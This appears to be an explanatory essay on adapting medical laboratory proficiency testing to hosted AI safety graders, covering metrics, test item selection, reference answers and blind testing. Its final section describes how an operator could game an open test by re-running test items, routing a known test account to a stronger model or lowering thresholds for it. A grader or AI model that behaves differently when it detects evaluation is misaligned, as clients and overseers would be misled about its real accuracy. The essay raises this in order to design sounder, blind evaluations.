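# Proficiency testing for hosted AI safety graders

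## Hosted safety graders and how medical laboratories are checked

A hosted safety grader is an online AI service that labels a text or a model's answer as safe or harmful. The company that runs the service is the operator, and its clients are the developers, researchers and regulators who rely on the verdicts. Clients cannot look inside the grader, and the operator can change it without telling them.

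Doctors are in a similar position with medical laboratories, because they have little means of checking the results they receive. Medicine deals with this partly through proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores the results they report. A similar scheme for graders would send the same texts to many graders and score their verdicts. Whether the method suits graders depends on how graders work and on exactly what it checks in laboratories.

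### What a grader takes in and returns

Graders come in three forms: moderation services, guard models that an operator hosts for others, and general-purpose models prompted to act as judges.

A client sends a text or image to a moderation service, which checks it against a fixed list of harm categories and returns a structured reply. In the service that OpenAI's *Moderation* documents, the reply contains an overall true-or-false flag for potentially harmful content. It also contains a flag for each of 13 categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, violence and advice on illicit acts, along with a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the category applies. In OpenAI's example, the service flags a single frame from a war film for violence, with a score of about 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores about 0.38.

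Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes how its moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, rates the severity of four kinds of objectionable content (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm) from 0 to 7. The rating represents how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, while OpenAI's score represents confidence. A text can be certainly violent but only mildly so. Microsoft's example of a level 3 text in the violence category is "Some people just need to be slapped." A client who asks for the service's coarser scale, which has only the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, would get a 2 for the same text.

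Guard models are language models that a developer has trained for safety classification. Some take two inputs, the content and a written policy to classify it under. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with weights that anyone may download. The client writes the policy, so a video game forum can have the model pick out posts about cheating. The model returns a conclusion together with its reasoning. Other organisations can host these models as a service. The University of California San Diego does so for holders of its access keys, and the university's guide, Triton AI's *Safety and security*, includes a sample policy under which any request for credentials or secret keys is a violation. The client of a hosted copy can download and study the published model, but cannot directly see what the host is running.

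A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with instructions to assess a text. OpenAI compared its guard models with one such model, gpt-5-thinking. The guard models did better when the task was to apply several policies at once and get every label right. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark of user queries to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did marginally better with a short hand-written prompt. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform a guard model that reasons from the policy. No form of grader is best at every task, so a scheme that admitted only one form would exclude strong graders.

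A grader can also combine these forms. OpenAI describes an internal system where small, fast classifiers pick out content in a sensitive area and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. A client of a service built this way would see a single verdict.

### What depends on the verdicts, and what the client cannot see

The most direct use is filtering. Microsoft's default text filter for models deployed through one of its hosted services catches anything rated medium severity or above. A developer who keeps the default adopts Microsoft's line between acceptable and unacceptable text, perhaps without reading the definitions. OpenAI more cautiously recommends that clients of its own service treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

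Researchers also use graders to produce benchmark scores. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, introduced Aymara AI, a platform that turns written safety policies into adversarial prompts, sends them to the models being tested and has an AI rater score the answers. Contreras validated the rater against human judgments and used the platform to evaluate 20 commercial models across 10 areas. At this scale nobody reads most of the answers, so the ranking of the models depends on the rater's accuracy.

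Safety graders also inform decisions about releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, uses the share of responses that OpenAI's policies do not disallow as its primary measure on difficult conversations. OpenAI runs these evaluations without the surrounding safeguards to ensure that the model's own behaviour meets the company's safety bar. According to another OpenAI safety report, an automatic grader scored the answers with a metric called "not_unsafe". Here the model's developer also operates the grader, and outside readers of the report become clients of a grader they cannot access. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in older reports are generally not comparable with new ones.

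A client usually cannot see the model's weights, the prompt or instructions around it, the thresholds that turn scores into flags, or the exact version in service. A client can infer from the war film example only that the threshold for violence is no higher than 0.86 and that the one for graphic violence is above 0.37. OpenAI's guide does not give the actual values. OpenAI also plans to upgrade the underlying model "continuously" and tells clients that rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

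### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader can go wrong in two directions, so one figure for accuracy is not enough. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it passes. Suppose that a grader receives 1,000 texts, of which 200 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 170 | 30 | 200 |
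| Harmless texts | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 170/200, or 85%, and specificity is 760/800, or 95%. The overall accuracy of 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passed every text would reach 80% without catching any harmful ones. The operator can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. A lower threshold flags more harmful texts but also more harmless ones.

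Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, depends on how common harmful text is. In the table, 170 of the 210 flagged texts are harmful, so precision is about 81%. If the same grader checks 10,000 texts of which only 100 are harmful, it flags 85 of those and also 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision falls to about 15%, even though the grader still catches the same share of harmful texts and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones.

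The two rates can also be used to calculate how the grader's errors affect a benchmark. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts, this grader reports 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 21%. For a model with a true rate of 5%, it reports 9%, so the real gap of 15 percentage points shrinks to 12. If the operator then changes the grader and its sensitivity drops to 75%, the worse model's reported rate falls from 21% to 19% even though the model hasn't changed.

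Operators publish performance figures, but these seldom include what a client needs for such calculations. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. The curve plots precision against recall (sensitivity) at every possible threshold, and a perfect classifier would have an area of 1. The figures run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. They are useful for judging the model in general, but they average over thresholds, so they do not give the sensitivity or specificity at the threshold that produces the flag. They also depend on how many harmful items each test set contains. OpenAI published the document in June 2026, but the evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024.

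### How a medical laboratory is checked

Proficiency testing is one of several checks on a medical laboratory. The most frequent is internal quality control. Every day, or with every batch, staff run control material with a known expected value alongside the patients' samples, and if the control result is wrong, they look for the fault before releasing results. This catches a failing instrument quickly, but the laboratory is checking its own work and may miss an error that affects its whole way of measuring.

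External quality assessment is the general name for outside checks on a laboratory. *External Quality Assessment Program for Next-Generation Sequencing-Based HIV Drug Resistance Testing* lists three main approaches: proficiency testing, rechecking of samples, and on-site evaluation. Proficiency testing is the most common. In *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2022) treat it as practically the same as external quality control, except that it also formally recognises good results.

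In the United States, all this is required by law. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, enforces the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Under the regulations, published in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, a laboratory has two main ways to get a full certificate. It can pass an inspection by CMS or its agent, or it can get accreditation from a private non-profit organisation that CMS has approved. States may also run their own systems if these are at least as strict. According to Medical Laboratory Observer's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, New York and Washington do, and New York requires laboratories to use the state's own proficiency testing programme. A laboratory that does not comply can lose its certificate or the right to perform a particular test.

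Tests in the low-risk "waived" class are exempt from compulsory proficiency testing. For other tests, it is compulsory only if the analyte, the substance or constituent being tested for, is on a regulated list. If it is not, the laboratory must still verify the test's accuracy at least twice a year, for example by splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory and comparing the results. Clients of graders could make a similar comparison today by sending one text to two services, though they could not tell from a disagreement alone which grader was wrong.

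### From the scheme organiser to the report

For a glucose test, for example, the scheme organiser prepares a batch of serum vials and sends them to every laboratory enrolled for glucose. The organiser is an independent body, which in the United States needs federal approval. Each distribution and scoring of samples is called a round. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a guide for laboratory staff, describes the usual schedule as three rounds a year, with five samples for each analyte.

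The vial comes with a booklet, because some samples need preparation that a patient's blood would not. After any such preparation, staff must treat the vial like any other specimen. The people who normally do the test must test the vial alongside the day's patient samples, using the usual analyser and reagents. They may not repeat the measurement more often than they would for a patient, so a laboratory that measures patients' glucose once cannot measure the vial five times and report the average. They may not discuss the result with another laboratory until the reporting deadline has passed. They also may not send the vial to another laboratory (called referral), even if they would routinely send a patient's specimen on for further tests.

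The analyst and the laboratory director sign a statement that they handled the sample in the routine way, and the laboratory submits its result. A late result scores zero. A copying error counts as a wrong answer, which makes sense, since it would harm a patient just as much. The organiser compares the result with a target value, allowing a set tolerance, and sends back a report. The report covers each of the five samples and shows how each type of test system performed among the participants, so a laboratory can see whether others with the same machine made the same error.

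CMS expects the laboratory to act on the report whatever the score. If four of five results are acceptable, the laboratory should still investigate the fifth. After a failing score, staff must find and correct the cause, and CMS tells them to check patients' results from the same period for any the fault may have affected. An operator whose grader fails a round should likewise review the grader's verdicts from that period, because clients may already have used them to filter content or publish benchmark scores.

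The procedure depends a good deal on the laboratory's honesty. The vial does not look like a patient's specimen, so staff know which sample is the test. That is why the procedure includes a signed statement.

### Origins and scale

Proficiency testing started as a voluntary exercise for making measurements comparable between laboratories, according to Clinical Laboratory News. The College of American Pathologists' *First CAP Chemistry Survey* reports that in 1946 a group of Pennsylvania pathologists under F. William Sunderman surveyed the accuracy of common chemical measurements across the state. Belk and Sunderman, who published the findings in 1947, had sent water-based solutions of nine analytes to about 60 laboratories. On average, 15% of the results were gross errors, around 50% were unsatisfactory and 35% were satisfactory, according to a summary by Ricós and colleagues. Plain solutions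 lack the proteins and fats that complicate measurement in blood, so difficult samples can hardly explain the poor results.

The College, a professional body, took up the idea nationally. *Seventy-five years of service*, a history of its programme, reports that each mailing in 1949 went to 650 laboratories, and about 500 returned results. The College opened the surveys to non-members in 1961. The federal government became involved through the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967, and the National Bureau of Standards later analysed the first two years (July 1969 to October 1971) of the testing programme for laboratories licensed under the act. The 1988 amendments extended federal standards to laboratories generally. Detailed regulations followed in 1992, and the testing rules began to apply to most laboratories in 1994. As of January 2020, about 35,967 laboratories had to enrol in an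 approved programme (CMS, 2022).

Nearly half a century passed between a survey in which only about a third of results were satisfactory and a general legal duty to take part in proficiency testing. The list of compulsory tests has also changed slowly. Haemoglobin A1c, a blood test for monitoring diabetes, was not in routine use before 1992. CMS added it to the list in a 2022 rule that took effect for testing in July 2024. A scheme for graders would need to be updated much more often. OpenAI reports that its internal policy-reading grader lets it revise a safety policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

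### Matching the two fields

The correspondence between laboratories and graders runs as follows:

| Medical laboratory testing | Hosted safety grading |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | Grader |
| Laboratory's owner and director | Operator |
| Doctor who orders the test | Client |
| Patient's specimen | Text, or a prompt with its answer |
| Analyte | Harm category |
| Proficiency testing sample | Test item |
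| Target value | Reference answer, the verdict that counts as correct |
| Referral to another laboratory | Passing the item to another model |

A grader's flag is a yes or a no, so it is closer to a test for whether a specimen contains a certain bacterium than to a glucose test, which measures a quantity. Laboratories perform many such yes-or-no tests, and the regulations cover them as determinations of "the presence or the absence" of an organism or substance. Ricós and colleagues note that some schemes for these tests evaluate laboratories by the percentage of correct answers over a cycle. That method would work for graders with hardly any change.

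The analogy's first weak point is the line that pairs analyte with harm category. A laboratory measures a physical property of a specimen, such as glucose concentration, which has a value whether or not anyone measures it correctly. Whether a text is harmful depends on a policy, and operators write different policies, so two graders could disagree about the same text without either being faulty. Instructions for shoplifting fall within OpenAI's "illicit" category, but none of Microsoft's four kinds of objectionable content is about illicit advice. Microsoft's definition of violence includes language that describes weapons and guns, while OpenAI's covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so a plain description of a rifle could fit Microsoft's definition but not OpenAI's. OpenAI also classifies hateful content about non-protected groups, such as chess players, as harassment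 rather than hate.

Medical laboratories do not always have a certain answer to check against either. Ricós and colleagues note that many common analytes have no reference method or reference material. In such cases, US regulations allow the organiser to use the average of the participants' results as the target, and the sample may go ungraded if the participants do not agree closely enough. The sample still has a true value, even though the organiser has no way to find it, whereas the correct answer for a contested text changes with the policy.

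A scheme organiser would therefore have to state the policy behind each reference answer. This is fairly simple for a guard model that reads a policy, since the organiser can send the policy with the text and test how well the model applies it. A conventional moderation service cannot take such an instruction. As OpenAI explains, this type of classifier is never given the safety policy and only infers it from examples that people have labelled. The organiser could score each service against its operator's own published definitions, but services with different definitions would then be hard to compare. If it scored every service against one common policy instead, some of the "errors" would only reflect an operator's decision to use a different definition.

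## Choosing test items and settling the right answers

The scheme organiser must choose a set of texts and settle on a reference answer for each, whichever policy it scores against. Organisers of laboratory schemes have long experience with both tasks. Some of their methods work for text almost unchanged, while others depend on the sample having a physical property to measure.

### What goes into a round

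A round can include only a small part of what graders see. CMS made a similar selection when it revised the list of compulsory laboratory tests. It began with 199 candidates that at least three of the 11 existing programmes offered. It kept those that laboratories performed at least 500,000 times a year, plus eight rarer ones that were clinically important, which left 73. It then cut the list to 34 based on evidence of health effects, and to 29 based on cost and feasibility.

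The organiser could use similar filters to choose harm categories. The exception for rare tests is worth copying, because requests for help with a biological weapon are uncommon, but missing one could matter more than missing thousands of insults. The organiser could not circulate sexual material involving children, although clients have good reason to want that category tested. CMS faced a similar problem when it proposed that programmes include dimorphic fungi every year. It withdrew the requirement after commenters pointed out that most of these fungi need a high-containment laboratory and are too dangerous to ship.

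The number of items a test needs grows quickly. If a grader catches 85% of 50 harmful items, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 10 percentage points. With 200 items it is about 5. Even 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts for each of 13 categories in four languages add up to 5,200 texts. Sending them to the grader is cheap, but people have to label them, and ten labellers per text at a minute each would need about 870 hours. That would cost about $10,400 at the $12 an hour that annotators earned for *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark with 13 language settings, and far more if the labellers were psychiatrists or chemists.

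Translating a single English test set would save money but miss local meanings. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese with prompts that people had written in those languages. About half of the prompts require local knowledge to understand.

Harmful texts are rare in real traffic, so a round that copied traffic would contain hardly any. For each category, Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, sampled 200 conversations that an automated system had marked as suspicious and 1,000 that looked safe, then weighted the results by how common each kind is. An organiser could do the same, but should vary the mix from round to round, because an operator who knew that half the items were harmful could set the grader's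 threshold to match that proportion. CMS dropped a plan to include one Gram-positive and one Gram-negative bacterium in every round of antibiotic susceptibility testing after commenters warned that results would become predictable.

The harmless items should include many that look harmful. Otherwise a grader that only reacts to alarming words would get perfect specificity. "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" is harmless under the ordinary policy that Alloula and colleagues used. Berlin and Swanda found that short definitions also cover violent fiction with no real target, hostility towards an AI and security questions with legitimate uses.

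Borderline texts are harder to find. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on part of a public dataset, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts that received a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The dataset already listed about 70% of these as adversarial. This is an efficient way to find hard items, but the organiser should report results on them separately from results on ordinary texts.

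### Checking the items and fixing the answers

The international standard for organisers, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), requires evidence that samples are homogeneous, so that every laboratory gets the same thing, and that they stay stable until the round ends. Homogeneity is easy to achieve with text because copies are exact, though the organiser should confirm that no service cuts off long items. The wording also stays the same, though its meaning may change over the years.

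A badly written item is a greater risk. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) built 18 small items in pairs to test whether models can tell an instruction from a quotation of one. In one pair, a command appears first inside a webpage that the model has to summarise and then as the user's own request. Reynolds wrote down the expected behaviour before looking at any model's output, but a pilot with three models still led to repairs. Reynolds reopened the expected answers for two items about an ambiguous "previous instruction" and excluded another pair from the paired scoring because both halves called for non-disclosure. All nine pairs also changed the task along with the feature under study, so a failure could have more than one cause. Because even 18 carefully prepared items had these problems, an organiser with thousands needs a trial with human readers before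 each round.

The organiser should settle the reference answers before releasing the items, and list the policy clause that supports each answer. ISO/IEC requires a disclosure policy that keeps participants from gaining an advantage by learning the answers early. A grader scheme could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer file on the first day. This would let anyone check later that the file had not changed, without revealing the answers. If an item proves faulty after release, the organiser can withdraw it for every grader and publish the reason.

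### Test material that behaves like the real thing

A test sample can give misleading results even when its contents are exactly right. Suppose that two glucose analysers agree on every patient's blood, but a preservative in the test serum makes one of them read 10% high. Its laboratory would fail the test even though its patients' results are sound. This distortion is called a matrix effect, where the matrix is everything in the sample except the substance being measured (the analyte). A sample is commutable if all methods respond to it as they do to patients' specimens.

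US organisers usually deal with matrix effects by comparing a laboratory only with peers that use similar instruments and reagents. Under the older rules, an organiser first had to show scientifically that the test material caused a bias. CMS removed this requirement in its 2022 rule, acknowledging that organisers typically had not met it because the work is slow and expensive. But peer grouping can hide an error that the whole group shares. If every machine of one make also reads real patients' blood 10% high, the laboratories using it will all match their peers and pass. CMS refused to allow grouping by batch of reagent because it could hide a faulty batch.

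For graders, the counterpart of processed serum is the textbook prompt. An invented request for bomb-making instructions, written in one tidy sentence, may be as harmful as a real user's rambling message, but a grader may recognise it much more easily. If two graders each caught 85% of harmful messages in real traffic, but caught 95% and 80% of the synthetic ones, the round would show a 15-point difference that doesn't exist in real traffic. The organiser could run several graders on both a labelled sample of real messages and the synthetic items to check whether the differences between graders are similar on both.

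Berlin and Swanda used both HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They describe WildChat as more realistic, and say that harmful content is rare in it and most cases are clear-cut. But they used the two sets for different comparisons, so their figures can't be used to check whether a grader performs similarly on both.

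US proficiency testing rules for microbiology require some samples to resemble those from real patients. A throat swab contains many harmless bacteria as well as any that cause disease, so a pure culture makes the laboratory's job too easy. The rules used to require that at least 50% of the samples in a year's bacteriology programme be mixtures of the main organism and normal flora, with the same minimum for fungi and for the group of bacteria that includes tuberculosis. The 2022 final rule lowered the minimum to 25% in all three fields. CMS said the lower figure better reflects actual patient samples. Its advisory committee had also discussed the difficulty of using mixtures to test antibiotic susceptibility.

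A grader scheme could likewise require a minimum share of items that place the harmful passage inside ordinary text, such as a threat in the middle of a long complaint about a late delivery. The organiser would do better to base that share on measurements of real traffic than to guess it, since the 50% rule was in place for about three decades before CMS corrected it.

### Four ways to set the correct value

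Laboratory organisers can set the correct value from known composition, a reference method, the results of expert laboratories, or the consensus of the participants.

The simplest way to settle the right answer is to prepare a test item of known composition. In *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested US veterinary laboratories using liver from healthy cattle, to which they had added lead at 16 micrograms per gram. They checked three portions twice each and found a mean of 16.35, with little variation. Thirteen of the 14 laboratories correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The other had sent its lead test to an outside laboratory, which reported only 0.24 micrograms per gram. Tkachenko and colleagues note that the liver did not come from a real case, which is the usual drawback of this method.

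An organiser can "spike" a text in the same way, by inserting a threat into a harmless letter. ISO/IEC allows yes-or-no answers to be based on knowledge of how an item was produced. But the organiser knows only what the text contains, and still needs the policy to decide whether that counts as harmful. The method therefore suits clear cases, such as an explicit threat against a named person under a policy that bans all such threats, but it does not settle whether a sarcastic remark is a threat.

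A reference method is a measuring procedure of known high accuracy. Nothing comparable exists for harm, and the nearest substitute is a policy so detailed that careful readers can hardly differ. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wrote such documents for three categories. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with decision steps and worked examples. They gave the documents to human annotators and to language models from three companies, and counted how often three raters failed to agree unanimously on whether a HarmBench conversation showed harmful intent:

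| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The human annotators often put a text in a neighbouring category, or flagged alarming words without working through the rules. The models applied the long document more consistently, but they could also share an error. And if a language model sets the reference answers, graders built on the same model have an unfair advantage. It is safer to use models as Berlin and Swanda do when drafting the policy. They treat disagreement between models from different companies as a sign of a gap in the policy, and a person then decides how to fill it.

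Using the participants' consensus as the right answer is the cheapest method but the least suitable for text. Graders often disagree. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found only moderate agreement among four automated safety measures, and in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples. Even when graders agree, they can all be wrong, because graders trained on similar data can miss the same things. If most of them passed a new kind of fraud, a vote would make that the correct answer and penalise any grader that flagged it. The organiser can still compare the graders' verdicts with the reference answers and recheck any item where most graders disagree with the reference.

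That leaves experts, which for text means people with a written policy.

### How much people disagree

For *BabelSafe*, ten annotators looked at each item with its risk category and the relevant safety rule, and decided whether it broke the rule. Individual annotators matched the benchmark's labels, produced by a language model, 88.1% of the time on simple queries and 72.6% of the time on answers written to fall near the boundary. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, human reviewers and GPT-4o also agreed less on ambiguous prompts (Cohen's kappa of 0.56) than on harmful instructions (0.71). Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

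Ferrao and colleagues selected difficult prompts from a dataset and had people relabel them. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts, and kappa between the new annotators was 0.55. A grader that agreed with every new label would have scored 72% against the old ones. Labels in the dataset as a whole are probably more accurate, because searching for prompts that confuse classifiers also tends to find mislabelled ones. But an organiser who took hard items and their labels from a public dataset would mark many correct verdicts as errors.

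Specialists do not necessarily agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement by comparing the differences between answers with the differences between raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit disorder.

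The statistic somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it comes out low whenever the answers are of similar quality. A scheme would also ask for a yes or a no instead of a rating, and three raters are very few. Even so, the disagreement was largely systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on whether the chatbot made its limits clear, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Adding more raters of both kinds would not reconcile these two standards, and an average of them would match neither.

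### When the experts split

The US rules let organisers declare a sample ungradable when it has no clear answer. Organisers used to have to look for consensus in only one group, either the participants or the referee laboratories, which the organiser designates to establish the correct response. Under the 2022 rule, they must look for consensus in both groups before declaring a sample ungradable.

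A grader scheme could keep the principle of a second attempt but, given the weakness of consensus among graders, replace the participants with a second human panel:

1. Ten qualified people label the item separately under the written policy. If at least eight agree, their verdict becomes the reference answer. ISO/IEC gives 80% as an example of such a threshold.
2. If fewer than eight agree, the organiser looks for the question that divides them. Where the policy leaves it open, the policy's author adds a ruling, and ten new people label the item.
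3. If the second panel also falls short, the item is ungradable.

The psychiatrists' dispute shows why the second step matters. A policy can settle in one line whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, but psychiatrists may still disagree about how much risk a vague remark about suicide carries, however carefully the policy is written.

The threshold would remove many more hard items than easy ones. If each of ten annotators independently matched the label at the rates found for *BabelSafe*, at least eight would match it on about 89% of the simple queries but only 45% of the borderline answers. Actual items vary more than this calculation assumes, but a scheme that discarded every split item would still test graders mostly on easy ones.

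CMS keeps an ungradable sample in the total and credits the laboratory with a pass. A laboratory with one ungradable sample and one error out of five therefore scores 80%, which is satisfactory for most tests. Leaving the ungradable sample out would give it three out of four, or 75%. This rule is harmless when ungradable samples are rare, but in a round of 200 texts with 60 ungradable, a grader that got 105 of the other 140 right would rise from 75% to 82.5%.

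Graders should get no such credit. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of counselling dialogues, leaves out items on which a specialist gave a neutral verdict when it compares a language model with two specialists, and a scheme could do the same. The scheme should also publish the number of ungradable items in each category and the share of them that each grader flagged. A client who runs a crisis line will want to know how often a grader flags doubtful messages about suicide, even if nobody can say whether it should.

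### Scoring without reference answers

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tried to measure safety without any labels. They considered a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models but has no labelled safety test in Norwegian. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model questions the model under test, and a judge model rates the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The safety score is the average rating, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

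They set three requirements in place of agreement with labels. First, the tool had to tell ordinary models from "abliterated" copies, which are equally capable but have lost their tendency to refuse. With the more capable local judges and auditors, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored better than one of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. Second, the model under test had to influence the scores more than the auditor or the judge did. Its effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Third, scores had to be stable when the test was repeated. For ordinary models, one run typically differed from the ten-run result by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs by 0.9. The 0.9 figure understates the variation, because the nine runs are among the ten they are compared with.

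Gautam and colleagues then compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored higher at every size, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, but in the language category it had more of the most severe failures at three of the four sizes. They therefore advise against reducing the results to a ranking.

The judge in this set-up does a grader's job, and the smallest one did it badly. Of the cases that GPT-5, the strongest model, rated serious, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable. The two larger local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5's own ratings were inconsistent in 4%. These figures measure disagreement with GPT-5, and nobody checked them against human verdicts.

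An organiser could borrow the first requirement to test graders in a language that has no labelled items yet. It would send a grader answers from an ordinary model and from its altered copy, and expect higher harm scores for the copy's answers. This would expose a grader that cannot interpret the language at all. But a grader that flagged half of all harmless texts could still score the copy's answers higher, so the method cannot replace the labels needed to measure sensitivity and specificity. It also covers only the kind of harm that refusals prevent. Gautam and colleagues validated the tool on eight scenarios, and they claim only that its scores respond to the model under test, not that the scores reflect safety in actual use. They name trials with deliberately faulty instruments as a next step.

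### One policy for all, or each operator's own

The choice of policy matters much more in some categories than others. Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label the same HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them from published sources such as OpenAI's moderation service. For hate speech, the labels from any two sources differed on no more than 2% of conversations. For non-violent crime, which can cover anything from copyright infringement to drug manufacture, they differed on 21% to 59%, depending on the pair. A common policy would therefore be only slightly unfair to operators on hate speech, but might be quite unfair to them on non-violent crime.

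Scoring each grader against its operator's stated policy avoids that, but rewards operators for writing lenient or vague policies. It would also leave many items ungradable, because published definitions are often a sentence or two long and leave borderline cases unresolved.

Sending the common policy with each item would not solve the problem either, even for graders that can read one. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 AI judges altered policies, including one under which any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the altered policies required changing more than 15%. With the ordinary policy, they were about as accurate as with no policy. They followed the altered policies more than twice as well when asked to sort texts into classes "1" and "2", with no mention of safety. An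 organiser should not reword the task this way to help graders, because clients ask whether a text is safe, and a test item should go through the same process as a client's text.

Policies can still affect models' verdicts. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, long documents with explicit exceptions made different models' verdicts much more similar. However, those documents refined the usual idea of harm rather than contradicting it, as the altered policies did.

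The most workable arrangement is to label every item under the common policy and under each operator's own, then compare graders only on the items where all these policies give the same answer. A comparison of OpenAI's and Microsoft's services, for example, would exclude instructions for shoplifting but keep a plain threat to kill someone. Each operator would get a separate score on the remaining items under its own policy, and the report would state how many of these items there were. The shared items would tend to be clear cases, so most graders would score well on them. One operator's unusual policy could also shrink the shared set for everyone. The organiser could then leave that grader out of the comparison and publish only its separate score. Graders that accept a client's policy would need an additional test using a policy that differs from the usual one, because their clients pay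 for the ability to follow such a policy.

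## Hiding the test from the grader

Well-chosen items with sound reference answers can still give a misleading score if the operator knows which texts are part of the test. In an open test, participants know they are being tested, as US laboratories do when the vials arrive. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as ordinary work. A blind test gives a closer measure of the results patients receive than an open test, which shows what a laboratory can do when it tries.

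### How open tests flatter laboratories

Tkachenko and colleagues describe an "averaging problem", in which a laboratory measures a test sample several times and reports the mean, but measures a patient's sample only once. Suppose a laboratory's measurements are right on average but have a standard deviation of 6%, and the scheme accepts anything within 10% of the true value. A patient's single measurement would fall outside that limit about one time in ten, but the mean of five measurements would do so only about one time in 5,000, so the laboratory would almost always pass.

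Laboratories can also prepare for the test. Tkachenko and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some stop their other work to recalibrate instruments, mix fresh standards and retrain staff on the procedure. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001), a report to the US Justice Department, cites a 1988 survey that found some laboratories gave test samples to a chosen analyst, ran them straight after calibration, or waited until the instrument was working at its best.

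The US rule that staff must handle test samples like patients' specimens forbids all this. Wadsworth Center's *Proficiency Testing Requirements*, New York State's guide to the rule, also tells laboratories to rotate the samples among the staff who do the test, so that the best analyst does not get every vial. The Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratories to keep the records, including the signed statement of routine handling, for at least two years. But an inspector mostly sees what the laboratory wrote down. If an analyst runs a sample five times and records one result, the extra runs won't show unless someone compares the file with the analyser's log. Referral, for which a laboratory can lose its certificate, is easier to prove because a second laboratory also has a record of the sample.

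The operator of a grader could do the same things in software. Some graders give different verdicts on the same text, so an operator could run each test text several times and take the majority verdict. If a grader catches a particular harmful text in 80% of runs, the majority verdict of five runs will catch it 94% of the time. An operator could also send traffic from a known test account to a larger model, or lower the threshold for that account. The operator would only have to change a setting once, whereas a laboratory has to take extra trouble over every vial. A signed statement would still be useful because a false one could have legal consequences, but a client has no way to check it.

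### When laboratories do not know

The clearest evidence comes from blood lead testing. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent portions of the same blood to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly, through the usual testing programme, and disguised as patient specimens. They scored both sets by the same federal criteria, which allow an error of 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever is greater. They found 4.5% of the open results unacceptable, compared with 17.7% of the blind results.

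In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on blind and open samples. Seven passed the open samples but scored below the 80% pass mark on the blind ones. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort on open samples, but that most of the differences are too small to matter clinically. A result just outside the tolerance counts as a failure even if it wouldn't change how a doctor treats the child.

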